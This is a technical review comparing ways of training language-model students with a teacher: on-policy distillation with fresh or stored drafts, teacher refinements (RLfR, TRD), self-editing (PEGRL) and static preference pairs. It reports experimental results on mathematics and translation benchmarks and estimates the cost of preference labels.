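RLfR's student writes new drafts at every step of training, and the teacher refines them all. CLAIR's revisions came from a single set of drafts that the student wrote before training. If old drafts work as well as new ones, a developer can run the teacher once and reuse its edits. Most of the evidence on this question comes from on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores each token of a draft without rewriting it.

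### Exposure bias and DAgger

A student trained only on other people's texts, which are mostly correct, gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use "exposure bias". *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares supervised fine-tuning to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who plays strong moves in positions that a novice rarely reaches.

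If a student can't recover from its mistakes, the share of tokens they affect grows with the length of the answer. Suppose the student makes one serious mistake per thousand tokens on average. In a 100-token answer, about 5% of the tokens will be the mistake or come after it, compared with about 37% in a 1,000-token answer. If the student could recover immediately, the share would be 0.1% at any length.

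The best-known remedy comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns to copy an expert's actions. A car that learns to steer from recordings of good driving sees hardly any examples of how to recover after drifting to the edge of the road. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), by Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell, introduced DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an algorithm that lets the learner act for itself. It collects the action the expert would have taken in each situation the learner reached, adds these to the existing data, retrains the learner on all of it, and repeats.

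Under plain imitation, the learner's total error can provably grow with the square of the task's length. Under DAgger, it grows only in proportion to the length if the expert can recover with little added error from the situations the learner gets into. DAgger needs data from new situations, but it also keeps its old data, so not every training example has to be new.

### Renewing preference labels

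Guo and colleagues applied a similar idea to preference pairs in online AI feedback (OAIF), their live version of DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, human raters preferred the OAIF student to one trained with standard DPO 64% of the time, preferred the standard student 8% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. OAIF also won on helpfulness (59% to 20%) and harmlessness (60% to 4%). The standard student's summaries improved at first, but got sharply worse after about 3,500 steps as the student overfitted the stored pairs. The OAIF student continued to improve.

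OAIF's answers were also longer, which raters tend to like. When Guo and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, OAIF still did better.

OAIF's labels also came from a model instead of people, so these results don't show how much the fresh drafts contributed. Label quality made a large difference. Raters gave the student's summaries 3.95 out of 5 when a large model had judged its drafts, but 3.41 when the judge was as small as the student. Standard DPO with human labels scored 3.46, so fresh drafts with a small judge had no advantage over old drafts with human labels.

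Another run used fresh drafts, but its labels came from a reward model trained beforehand on older answers. The resulting student won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the full OAIF student. As in the earlier RLAIF experiments, direct judgements from a language model worked better than a reward model.

A cleaner test would compare the student's current drafts with drafts it wrote before training, using the same teacher for both. Researchers have run this test for on-policy distillation.

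### How on-policy distillation works

The student writes a draft, and the teacher calculates how probable it finds each token given the prompt and the student's text up to that point. The advantage of the token at position $t$ is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

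Here $\pi_T$ is the frozen teacher, and $c_t$ is the prompt followed by the prefix, the part of the draft before position $t$. SDPO uses the same formula with the self-teacher in place of $\pi_T$. The advantage, averaged over the tokens the student might write at a position, is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from student to teacher, so it is zero when the two agree exactly.

In the translated question about Jia Yingchun, suppose the student gives the wrong character 莹 a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.02. The advantage is $\log(0.02/0.60)$, or about −3.4. If both then give the next character, 春, a probability of 0.95, its advantage is zero. Unlike in RLfR, the penalty applies to the wrong character itself.

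The teacher responds to each prefix separately and never writes a corrected sentence. Once the student has written 莹, every later prefix contains that mistake. A refinement changes the mistake and can also adjust everything after it.

Thinking Machines give an example in which this matters, a puzzle about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, treated the puzzle as an arithmetic problem. The teacher, a much larger Qwen3 model, gave the heaviest penalties to tokens that began misleading lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it followed predictably from the reasoning before it. In this case the penalties were well placed, since the student's real error was to start doing arithmetic.

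In the basic version of the method, the teacher scores only the tokens that the student wrote, so the update doesn't single out the correct character, 迎. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which can directly raise the probability of 迎. The report's reason for this choice is that scoring only the sampled tokens makes the updates noisy and often destabilises training.

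Several large models released in 2026 use on-policy distillation, mainly to combine specialist models into one. DeepSeek first trained separate experts in domains such as mathematics and programming, then used more than ten of them as teachers for one student. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a similar stage between rounds of reinforcement learning for Nvidia's model, which combines specialised skills and limits the performance lost during training. According to independent research notes on *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's model also learned from several teachers this way, after its developers had trained nine experts with reinforcement learning.

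### Old drafts against new ones

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, tested whether the drafts must be renewed during training. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the current student writes new drafts at every step. In their alternative, Semi-OPD, the student writes one draft per problem before training, and the teacher scores each draft once. The advantages still change during training because the student's log-probabilities are recalculated at every step.

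They compared the two methods on 17 student–teacher pairs, using models with 1.5 billion to 235 billion parameters. All the students trained on the same set of about 14,000 mathematics problems. Within each pair, the two runs used the same problems in the same order, with the same loss, learning rate and limit on draft length, and differed only in which version of the student wrote the drafts. The test problems came from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME and from a Harvard–MIT competition in February 2026.

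Old drafts did better than fresh ones for 14 of the 17 pairs of models. The table gives eight of them. The average gain is Semi-OPD's lead in percentage points, averaged over training, and the final gain is its lead at the last step. The overlap measures how similar the two models' predictions were before training.

| Student | Teacher | Initial overlap | Final gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
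| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.9% | +9.4 | +7.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 62.5% | +9.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 63.4% | +13.1 | +5.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 56.9% | +2.6 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Its own mathematics expert | 89.3% | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Polaris-7B | 86.8% | −2.6 | −0.7 |
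| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | 79.7% | +1.4 | −1.4 |

Zhao and colleagues measured the overlap by taking each model's 64 most probable next tokens at every position in the student's initial drafts and counting how many appeared on both lists. An overlap of 62.5% means the lists shared 40 tokens on average. The student tended to gain more from old drafts when the overlap was lower ($r = -0.73$ across the 17 pairs).

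Old drafts won in 14 of the 17 pairs, but in four of those 14 the average gain was less than one point. They won in all eleven pairs with Qwen3 students but in only three of the other six. The Qwen3 pairs also had nearly all of the lowest overlaps, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between model families. The correlation is weaker among the Qwen3 pairs alone, at about −0.55.

The largest advertised gain, 13.6 points, comes from a separate comparison for the pair Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In that comparison, ordinary on-policy distillation used drafts of up to 16,000 tokens, while Semi-OPD used drafts of up to 4,000. With equal limits, the final gain for that pair was 9.5 points, which is still a large improvement from using older data.

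The production models may be consistent with this result. DeepSeek, Nvidia and Moonshot AI distil from specialists, and a specialist trained from a model closely related to the student probably has high overlap with the student. The one production pair that Zhao and colleagues tested, from Nemotron-Cascade 2, had the highest overlap of all and did equally well with either kind of draft.

#### Why fresh drafts can do worse

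Zhao and colleagues argue that a good draft has to be close to what both models would write. It should contain the student's mistakes, but the teacher also has to be able to score it reliably. When the two models differ a lot, the student's fresh drafts tend to grow longer and more repetitive during training, until the teacher is scoring text unlike anything it would write. The initial drafts can't deteriorate this way because they stay fixed during training.

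A test in which the drafts changed halfway through training supports this explanation. For pairs with low overlap, students that switched from other data to fresh drafts ended up about as accurate as students that had used fresh drafts from the start, so those that had first trained on old drafts lost some of their gains. For a pair with 86.8% overlap, the switch improved the student.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that old drafts contained more tokens with a positive advantage in 15 of the 16 pairs they measured. This is weaker evidence, because some difference is automatic. A student sampling from its own probabilities tends to pick tokens it rates highly, so the average advantage can never be positive on fresh drafts, though it can be on old ones.

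Exposure bias is still a concern. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the student's initial drafts with teacher-written ones in two student-teacher pairs and changed nothing else, both students did worse. An initial round of SFT on the teacher's answers also lowered the final accuracy, although it brought the student's predictions slightly closer to the teacher's.

The result also depends on how competent the student is. When Zhao and colleagues started from a base model, which had no instruction training, fresh drafts did better than old ones because the model's initial drafts were too poor to learn much from. With the same teacher, an instruction-trained student again did better with old drafts. RLfR's students are more like the instruction-trained student, since they first train on 400,000 translations per language pair.

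The drafts' age was also less of a problem here than it might be in longer training. The first hundred steps use about 12,800 problems, and the student sees no draft twice in that time. Old drafts might lose their advantage over ten or twenty passes.

#### Fresh drafts that stay near the teacher

If the trouble with fresh drafts is their distance from the teacher, then moving them closer should help. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation*, did this by sampling drafts from a mixture of the two models:

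$$q(v) \propto \pi_\theta(v)^{1-\eta}\, \pi_T(v)^{\eta}$$

Here $v$ is a possible next token, and $\eta$ sets the teacher's influence, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete control). Suppose the student assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens, and the teacher assigns them 0.4 and 0.6. With $\eta = 0.5$, the mixture assigns them about 0.71 and 0.29. Running both models for every token would be slow, so Chen and colleagues train a third model to imitate the mixture and write the drafts.

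They also measured how ordinary fresh drafts change. At several points in training, they had the teacher continue both the student's partial solution and its own partial solution to the same problem, and a separate model rated the results. By the end of training, the continuation of the student's text was clearly worse for about 24% of problems. With the mixture, the figure stayed near zero.

The students were base models, for which Semi-OPD had failed. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 35.4% accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks with the mixture, compared with 28.5% with ordinary on-policy distillation. A smaller student averaged 17.5%, compared with 16.1%. So when the initial drafts are too weak to reuse, a developer can generate new ones and still keep them within the teacher's range.

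### What the teacher teaches after a mistake

DAgger's expert provides the action to take in the situation the learner has reached. A language model instead assigns probabilities to continuations of a text, and the most probable continuation of a flawed argument may be more of the same argument.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested this by training on 904 mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved no more than 75% of the time. The frozen teacher was usually Qwen3-4B. They tried full fine-tuning and several lighter methods, some of which left the student's weights unchanged and added a learned signal to its prompt or internal activations. The student became less accurate in all eight configurations they counted. Its probabilities still moved closer to the teacher's during training, so the optimisation was working.

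Yang and colleagues conclude that the teacher's scores can reinforce an error once it is part of the prefix. If a solution says that 15 × 12 is 170, a teacher may give a high probability to a next line that uses 170, because that line follows from the text so far. Matching the teacher there makes the student better at continuing from the wrong number.

The experiment doesn't establish this mechanism, and its results are noisy. The main test, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Three repetitions of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points, and the untrained student's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7%. If each configuration were independent and equally likely to raise or lower accuracy, all eight would lower it less than 1% of the time, but the configurations share models and test problems, so they aren't independent. Yang and colleagues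 also excluded another configuration from the count because they interpreted its change as recovery from damage done by earlier training.

The same training code improved a smaller student on school mathematics, from 43.6% to 48.2%, which makes a programming error unlikely. But the models, the problems and the student's starting ability all differed between the two experiments, so the comparison doesn't show that the failed problems caused the decline.

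### Refining the draft before distillation

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, describe a further problem with scoring a flawed draft. Suppose the draft contains "15 × 12 = 170" and the teacher favours "Wait" as the next word, to start a correction. The draft continues without "Wait", so the mistake is still uncorrected at the next position and the teacher may favour "Wait" again. The student can learn to interrupt itself, but the teacher never shows it what should come next.

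Their method, Trajectory-Refined Distillation (TRD), brings refinement into on-policy distillation. The current student writes a draft $y_o$, and the teacher rewrites it as $y_r$. The student then trains to match the teacher's probabilities along the rewritten text, by minimising

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_o, y_{r,<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{r,<t})\big)$$

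averaged over the length of the text. The teacher's side of the formula includes the original draft and the student's side doesn't, so the student learns to write the improved solution without first writing the flawed one. TRD also uses the words of the refinement, which RLfR discards. If the teacher corrects 170 to 180, the update directly raises the probability of 180.

Researchers don't agree on whether training on a teacher's edits of the student's drafts counts as on-policy. Jiang and colleagues describe the rewritten text as something the student might plausibly write. *Pass the Baton* (2026) classifies TRD as off-policy because the student trains on text that it didn't sample. Edits of fresh drafts fall between the two categories because the teacher decides the final wording but starts from the student's own text.

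With a frozen Qwen3-8B as the teacher, a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 37.9% on five sets of competition problems after TRD, compared with 33.3% before training and 35.8% after ordinary on-policy distillation, which uses token scores on raw drafts. GRPO, which used the correct answers and no teacher, reached 37.1%, less than one point below TRD.

A second experiment is closer to the comparison between edits and other kinds of text. Here the teacher was the student itself with a correct solution in its prompt, and Jiang and colleagues varied the text on which the student and this self-teacher were compared. These are the average accuracies on the same five sets of problems:

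| Text used for training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.3% | 41.4% |
| The student's fresh draft | 36.3% | 47.2% |
| A solution by the larger Qwen3-14B | 36.1% | 49.3% |
| The dataset's reference solution | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| A refinement of the fresh draft | 37.7% | 50.1% |

Training on refinements worked best for both students, although for the larger one it tied with training on the reference solutions, which were not adapted to its drafts. Training on its own drafts worked worst for that student, even though they were the most on-policy. Refining also beat selection by one point, since the 4-billion-parameter student averaged 36.7% when it wrote eight drafts per problem and trained only on the correct ones, compared with one point more for TRD. When all eight drafts are wrong, selection leaves nothing to train on, but the self-teacher can still repair one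 of them.

These results favour editing a fresh draft over scoring it, at least in mathematics. They don't show that the draft had to be fresh, because TRD renews the drafts throughout training and has no version with stored refinements.

### Cached and fresh refinements

No study seems to have compared stored edits of a student's early drafts with edits of new drafts made during training, while keeping the student, teacher and update the same. CLAIR shows that a student can learn from stored edits of its initial drafts, but it did not test edits of new ones. Almost all the evidence from 2026 concerns token scores on mathematics problems, where a single draft can run to thousands of tokens.

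Semi-OPD's success may not carry over to RLfR's reward. In Semi-OPD, the update weakens as the student learns. Once the student's probability for 莹 has fallen from 0.60 to the teacher's 0.02, the advantage is zero and training stops lowering it. A stored RLfR reward doesn't change as the student learns. If an old draft scored below average, each new pass would keep lowering the probability of its tokens, including the correct ones, even after the student had stopped making the mistake. Clipping and the KL penalty would slow this down, but wouldn't make the old reward correct for the updated student.

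SFT on stored refinements should stay useful for longer, because a good translation remains a good target whatever the student currently writes. But the refinements would no longer address the student's latest errors. This may matter little for single sentences, because a forty-token translation leaves much less room than a long proof for a mistake to spread or for fresh drafts to drift away from the teacher.

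## Experiments comparing refinement with static preference pairs

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of the refinement loop against static pairs in their work on RLfR. Starting from LLaMA-3.1-8B after its SFT stage, they trained one model with DPO and another with RLfR. In a third run, the student wrote fresh drafts and was rewarded for matching a fixed reference that the teacher had written without seeing the drafts.

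Lee and colleagues tested the students on FLORES-200, a set of sentences from Wikimedia sites with professional translations into about 200 languages. COMET scores each translation by comparing it with the source sentence and the professional version, here on a scale from 0 to 100. They also used M-ETA, the percentage of translations that contain an accepted form of a particular name. Its test sentences include the question about Jia Yingchun. M-ETA checks only the name, so a clumsy sentence with the right name counts as correct.

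| Training | COMET | Gain over SFT | M-ETA | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 88.23 | – | 26.56% | – |
| DPO | 88.63 | +0.40 | 27.19% | +0.63 |
| Reinforcement learning with fixed references | 88.80 | +0.57 | 28.20% | +1.64 |
| RLfR | 88.93 | +0.70 | 29.35% | +2.79 |

RLfR has the best score on both metrics, but it differs from DPO in several ways, including the age of the drafts, the loss and what the teacher does. The run with fixed references helps to separate these effects, because it should differ from RLfR only in whether the teacher sees the draft. That run achieves 0.57 of the 0.70 points that RLfR gains in COMET, and refinement adds the other 0.13. Refinement accounts for more of the gain on names, where it adds 1.15 of the 2.79 points.

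Other work on translation also suggests that reinforcement learning without any edits can beat training on static pairs. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) compares PPO, using rewards from xCOMET, a relative of COMET, with Contrastive Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO. PPO produced better translations with both sentence-level and token-level rewards.

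### How large the differences are

Lee and colleagues report one score per method, with no margin of error. In their earlier experiment on the amount of SFT data, the same model trained on the same 400,000 sentence pairs per language pair had a COMET score of 88.28, compared with 88.23 here. If those were separate runs, apparently identical training can change the score by 0.05, so a lead of 0.13 is hard to interpret.

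The M-ETA scores allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. Within each language they move in steps of about 0.14 points, which implies about 730 test sentences per language, or roughly 3,660 in all. On that count, the student trained with refinement translated about 42 more names correctly than the one trained on fixed references. If the two students differed on a tenth of the sentences, the standard error of the gap would be about half a point, and the lead would be a little more than twice the standard error. This estimate covers only the chance variation in which sentences are in the test, and training again with a different random seed could move the scores further.

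Lee and colleagues also trained two smaller students, Qwen3-1.7B and Zoom's own ZLM-2.3B, and compared them with their SFT versions, though not with DPO or fixed references. These are the M-ETA scores for all three students, with each version of the reward:

| Student | SFT only | COMET reward | Edit-distance reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 26.56% | 29.35% | 29.62% | 29.71% |
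| ZLM-2.3B | 21.54% | 23.38% | 23.50% | 23.96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.91% | 22.18% | 22.91% | 23.00% |

Every version improved on SFT, but the COMET reward improved Qwen3-1.7B by only 0.27 points, or about ten more names. Edit distance may help because a misspelled name always changes it but may barely change the COMET score. Edit distance's advantage is small, though, and LLaMA-3.1-8B got its best COMET scores with the COMET reward.

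The gains also depended on the language. With the COMET reward, LLaMA-3.1-8B's score rose from 40.6% to 44.9% in Spanish and from 32.9% to 37.6% in Korean, but only from 4.4% to 4.7% in Chinese, a difference of two names. Lee and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to inconsistent references. That is plausible because the Chinese score is so far below the others, but the student output they defend as an example, 贾英春, is not the correct Chinese name for Jia Yingchun.

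### When the test resembles the training

RLfR's best COMET score comes from the version trained with COMET as its only reward. The reference text is the teacher's refinement in training and a professional translation in testing, but the metric is the same. A student trained this way can learn to produce text that COMET scores highly as well as learning to translate. The DPO student was not trained with a COMET reward, so part of RLfR's 0.30-point lead over it may come from training on the test metric. The comparison with the run that used fixed references is fairer if that run had the same reward.

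In the December revision, Lee and colleagues report that RLfR also did better when language models judged the translations. This makes it less likely that the gains are purely a quirk of COMET. But these judges have biases too, and a student trained on one language model's refinements may pick up patterns that another scores highly.

M-ETA is not part of the reward, but it measures how well a translation follows one of the teacher's instructions, which is to put names into their standard form. If the teacher wrote the fixed references without this instruction, the extra 1.15 points could come from the wording of the prompt rather than from the teacher seeing the draft. Giving the teacher the same instruction in both runs would show which explanation is right. The Korean example about *Squid Game* doesn't suggest that the teacher needs a draft to get names right, since its fixed reference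 also has the correct title and hero.

Two of the failures that Lee and colleagues list could be side effects of the same instruction. The RLfR student changed the size of a 12-by-12-inch canvas to 30 by 30 centimetres, and it translated the Korean word for copper as "Guri", a city whose name has the same spelling. Both errors would be natural for a student that had learned to localise too much, although two examples can't establish this.

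### A weak opponent

Each pair for the DPO run used the student's translation as the rejected answer and the teacher's independent translation as the preferred one. In the CLAIR experiments, a similar dataset helped the student mainly through SFT on the teacher's answers. Lee and colleagues' student had already trained on 400,000 of the teacher's translations per language pair, and by then adding more no longer helped. Pairs that are useful mainly for imitating the teacher were therefore unlikely to improve the student much further.

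Some evidence favours pairing a teacher's answer with the student's. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) found that DPO worked better with these pairs than with two answers from the student. But they had GPT-4 or Claude choose the winner, so the student's answer could win when it was better. In RLfR's DPO run, the teacher's translation was always the preferred one, however good the student's was.

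A stronger baseline would be DPO on pairs of drafts and refinements. CLAIR and the experiments by Misra and colleagues both show that a student can learn from a stored set of edits, and with such pairs the teacher would do the same work in both methods. Without this run, we can't tell from RLfR's lead over DPO whether the loop beats static pairs in general or only the kind used in the comparison.

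At 4,480 drafts per step, 400 steps of RLfR need about 1.8 million teacher refinements. Either of the other runs would need only one independent teacher translation for each of the 50,000 source sentences, so RLfR's teacher may produce about 36 times as many outputs. Lee and colleagues don't compare the methods with an equal number of teacher outputs.

### Editing without a teacher

Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PEGRL*, found larger gains from editing in translation, although the student edited its own drafts without a teacher. For each source sentence, the student writes eight draft translations and then eight edits of each, 72 texts in total. The reward for an edit combines COMETKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference, and a measure of overlap with a human translation. The reward for a draft is the average reward of its eight edits. The student therefore learns to write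 drafts that it can edit into good translations, and to edit them well.

The argument for this design is statistical. GRPO's baseline, the average reward of a small group, is a noisy estimate. The variance of the reward $R$ of an edited translation has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{draft}]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid \text{draft})\big]$$

The variance in reward has two parts, one from differences between drafts and one from differences between edits of the same draft. Suppose a student is equally likely to write either of two drafts, whose edits have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.8, and that the rewards for each draft's edits have a standard deviation of 0.05. The first part is then 0.01 and the second is 0.0025. Comparing only edits of the same draft removes the first part, so estimating the average reward equally well takes a fifth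 as many samples. Shen and colleagues therefore give the editing updates eight times the weight of the translation updates. This worked better than either using equal weights or dropping the translation updates.

The student gets no edit reward for copying its draft unless the draft's estimated quality is at least 0.95. In RLfR, by contrast, a draft earns the full edit reward when the teacher leaves it unchanged. The difference makes sense because a student that edits its own drafts could otherwise learn to leave them unchanged, whereas RLfR's teacher is frozen and doesn't learn from the reward.

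The baseline was MT-R1-Zero, which uses GRPO on translations alone. It used the same training sentences and the same type of reward, with 72 translations per sentence. The table gives xCOMET scores on WMT24, a standard translation benchmark. Neither method trained on xCOMET, though xCOMET is related to COMETKiwi.

| Direction | Student | Untrained | MT-R1-Zero | PEGRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Finnish | Qwen3-8B | 58.15 | 69.79 | 76.49 |
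| English to Turkish | Qwen3-8B | 63.04 | 68.98 | 73.51 |
| English to Chinese | Qwen3-0.6B | 64.45 | 67.16 | 68.40 |
| Chinese to English | Qwen3-0.6B | 75.62 | 77.74 | 78.28 |

PEGRL's gains over MT-R1-Zero are large for Finnish and Turkish, which the untrained student translated poorly, and small between English and Chinese. Judgments by two language models showed the same pattern. For Finnish, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview preferred PEGRL's translation for 540 of 998 sentences and MT-R1-Zero's for 310. The counts for Chinese to English were 459 and 453. RLfR's students had long SFT before the loop, which may be another reason refinement added so little there.

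PEGRL's scores are for translations that the student has edited, while MT-R1-Zero translates in one pass, so some of PEGRL's lead could come from the extra pass. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 Finnish training sentences, Shen and colleagues also scored PEGRL's first drafts. These still scored higher than MT-R1-Zero's translations on both parts of the reward, so practice at editing also improved the student's first drafts.

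The same experiment comes close to the missing comparison of stored and fresh refinements. One student practised editing on drafts it wrote during training, and another on 7,000 examples collected beforehand. Both students' translation updates used the ordinary reward. The student with fresh drafts scored clearly higher on COMETKiwi and marginally higher on text overlap. This favours fresh drafts, unlike the Semi-OPD results on mathematics, but here the student was learning to edit and had no teacher's edits to learn from.

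Reinforcement learning for translation can also work without edits. *SSR-Zero* describes a 7-billion-parameter student that scored its own translations during training, using 13,000 source sentences and no references. It outperformed the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on translation between English and Chinese, and adding COMET to the reward improved it further. PEGRL and this method show that a student can improve considerably by training on its own fresh drafts, so an evaluation of a frozen teacher has to measure how much the teacher adds to that improvement.

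### Supervised fine-tuning on a better teacher

A flaw that Sharma and colleagues found in earlier tests of AI feedback supports the case for simpler data. Developers often trained a model with SFT on answers from GPT-3.5, then with DPO on pairs judged by GPT-4. The DPO stage usually improved the model a lot, and developers credited the feedback. But GPT-4 is stronger than GPT-3.5, so the improvement might have come from the stronger model rather than from using it as a judge.

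Sharma and colleagues tested this with single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For the AI-feedback method, they used SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts and DPO with GPT-4's judgements on the rest. The alternative was SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. They measured how often a judge preferred each student's answers to those of an older GPT-3 model on 805 instructions.

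For most base models, AI feedback raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat AI feedback for every base model tested, and the same was true with Claude in place of GPT-4. Adding GPT-4's feedback after SFT on GPT-4's answers made no significant difference. If anything, the test favoured AI feedback, because the same model judged both the training pairs and the final answers.

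RLfR avoids this flaw because the same teacher provides both the SFT data and the refinements. Its students also improved after further SFT had stopped helping, which suggests that reinforcement learning can produce gains beyond those from imitating a strong teacher. It is unclear how much of the improvement reflects better translation and how much comes from training to score well on COMET.

Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to feedback from people, who find it easier to compare answers than to write them. A language model needs no more compute to write an answer than to compare two, and perhaps less, because comparing requires it to read both.

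### Static pairs from weak models

Static pairs can work well even when both answers come from weak models. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO needs a consistent difference in quality between the two answers, and that the preferred answer doesn't have to be better than what the student already writes.

Their main experiment starts from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that has finished its SFT stage. Its developers' own preference data uses answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters, scored by GPT-4o at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and replaced everything else. A small model wrote every preferred answer, and a still smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected answer. No judge checked the pairs. The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks, on which the student began at 57.2:

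| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Best-scored answers in the original Tülu 3 data | Lower-scored answers | Various | 63.0 |

The pairs from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did as well as the original data. About a third of the student's gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, where the student's score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. That benchmark also accounts for nearly all of the Qwen pairs' 0.4-point lead over the original data. The same pairs matched the official preference data for another open model, OLMo 2, with averages of 55.0 and 54.8.

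In a toy experiment, Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote about 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, making nearly every word a new heading. After DPO with the preference reversed, it wrote 1.1. The model had learned to move in the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one, and it went far beyond both.

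Training on static preference pairs can improve a student beyond its data, but the pairs don't limit how far the student moves in the preferred direction. SFT could overshoot too, since training on answers with nine headings led the student to write an average of 24.6. RLfR's edit reward should limit overshooting, because drafts with too many headings would lose reward if the teacher removed the extra ones.

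Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for a simple classifier. The student, the two teachers and the correct rule are each an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and a model is more accurate the closer its arrow is to the correct one. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the angles between the correct arrow and those of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers' arrows. It can improve the student if

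$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, (e_0 \cdot e_\Delta) > 0$$

where $e_0$ is the part of the student's arrow that points away from the correct rule, and $e_\Delta$ is the corresponding part of the difference between the teachers. With $\alpha_c = 0.3$, $\alpha_r = 0.1$ and a much better student at $\alpha_0 = 0.8$, the first term is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$. The second term is harmful only when the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so this term is usually close to zero. Real language models learn from much the same text and may share many errors, so the assumption is less secure for them.

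These results complicate the case for edits. Two independent answers from different models have all the irrelevant differences that edits are supposed to remove, yet the student still improved because those differences averaged out over a large dataset. It gained more from DPO with preferred answers from the 3-billion-parameter model than from SFT on answers from a 72-billion-parameter one. That seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues, but their students were base models with little or no earlier SFT. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already trained on strong answers and had less to gain from more of them, and the same is true of RLfR's students.

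Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets by pairing answers from Qwen models of different sizes, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The student generally improved more as the average rating difference between preferred and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, but larger differences brought no further benefit. Training on pairs of answers from the 72-billion-parameter model and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the student worse. In those runs, the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fell, and they suspect that the student was learning to avoid answers much better than its own.

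A light edit may fall below that threshold, since correcting one name in a paragraph would hardly change a rating out of five. But the threshold comes from independent answers, which differ in many irrelevant ways that can obscure the useful difference. An edited answer has fewer irrelevant differences from the original, so a smaller improvement might be enough. Testing this would require pairs that vary the size of the improvement separately from the overlap between the answers.

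## The cost of preference data and of a teacher in the loop

Lee and colleagues present RLfR partly as a way to save effort and money, since they consider preference datasets costly to build and slow to change. Slator reports that the method eliminates "large-scale, human-labeled triplets", each a source text with a better and a worse translation. The saving depends on who would have labelled the data, because a person's judgement can cost thousands of times as much as a model's.

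### What goes into a preference dataset

A developer may have to pay for prompts, candidate answers, labels, quality checks and, later, replacements for outdated data. Prompts can come from a public collection. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, for example, took 32,000 from UltraFeedback. Candidate answers take computing time to generate unless the collection already includes them.

Human preference labels are expensive. If an annotator earns $20 an hour and needs five minutes to compare two long answers, each label costs $1.67 in wages, and 32,000 labels cost about $53,000. Having a second annotator check every pair would double the cost.

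Using a small model as the judge is far cheaper. Lee and colleagues give the price of GPT-4o-mini as $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million tokens written. If each answer has 400 tokens, a judge comparing two answers reads 800 tokens and writes one, which costs about $0.00012. At that rate, 32,000 labels cost about $4, plus a little for reading the prompts and instructions. Larger judges and more answers per prompt raise the price, and the GPT-4o scores in the original Tülu 3 preference data cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues paid nothing for labels because they assumed that the larger of two small models had written the better answer.

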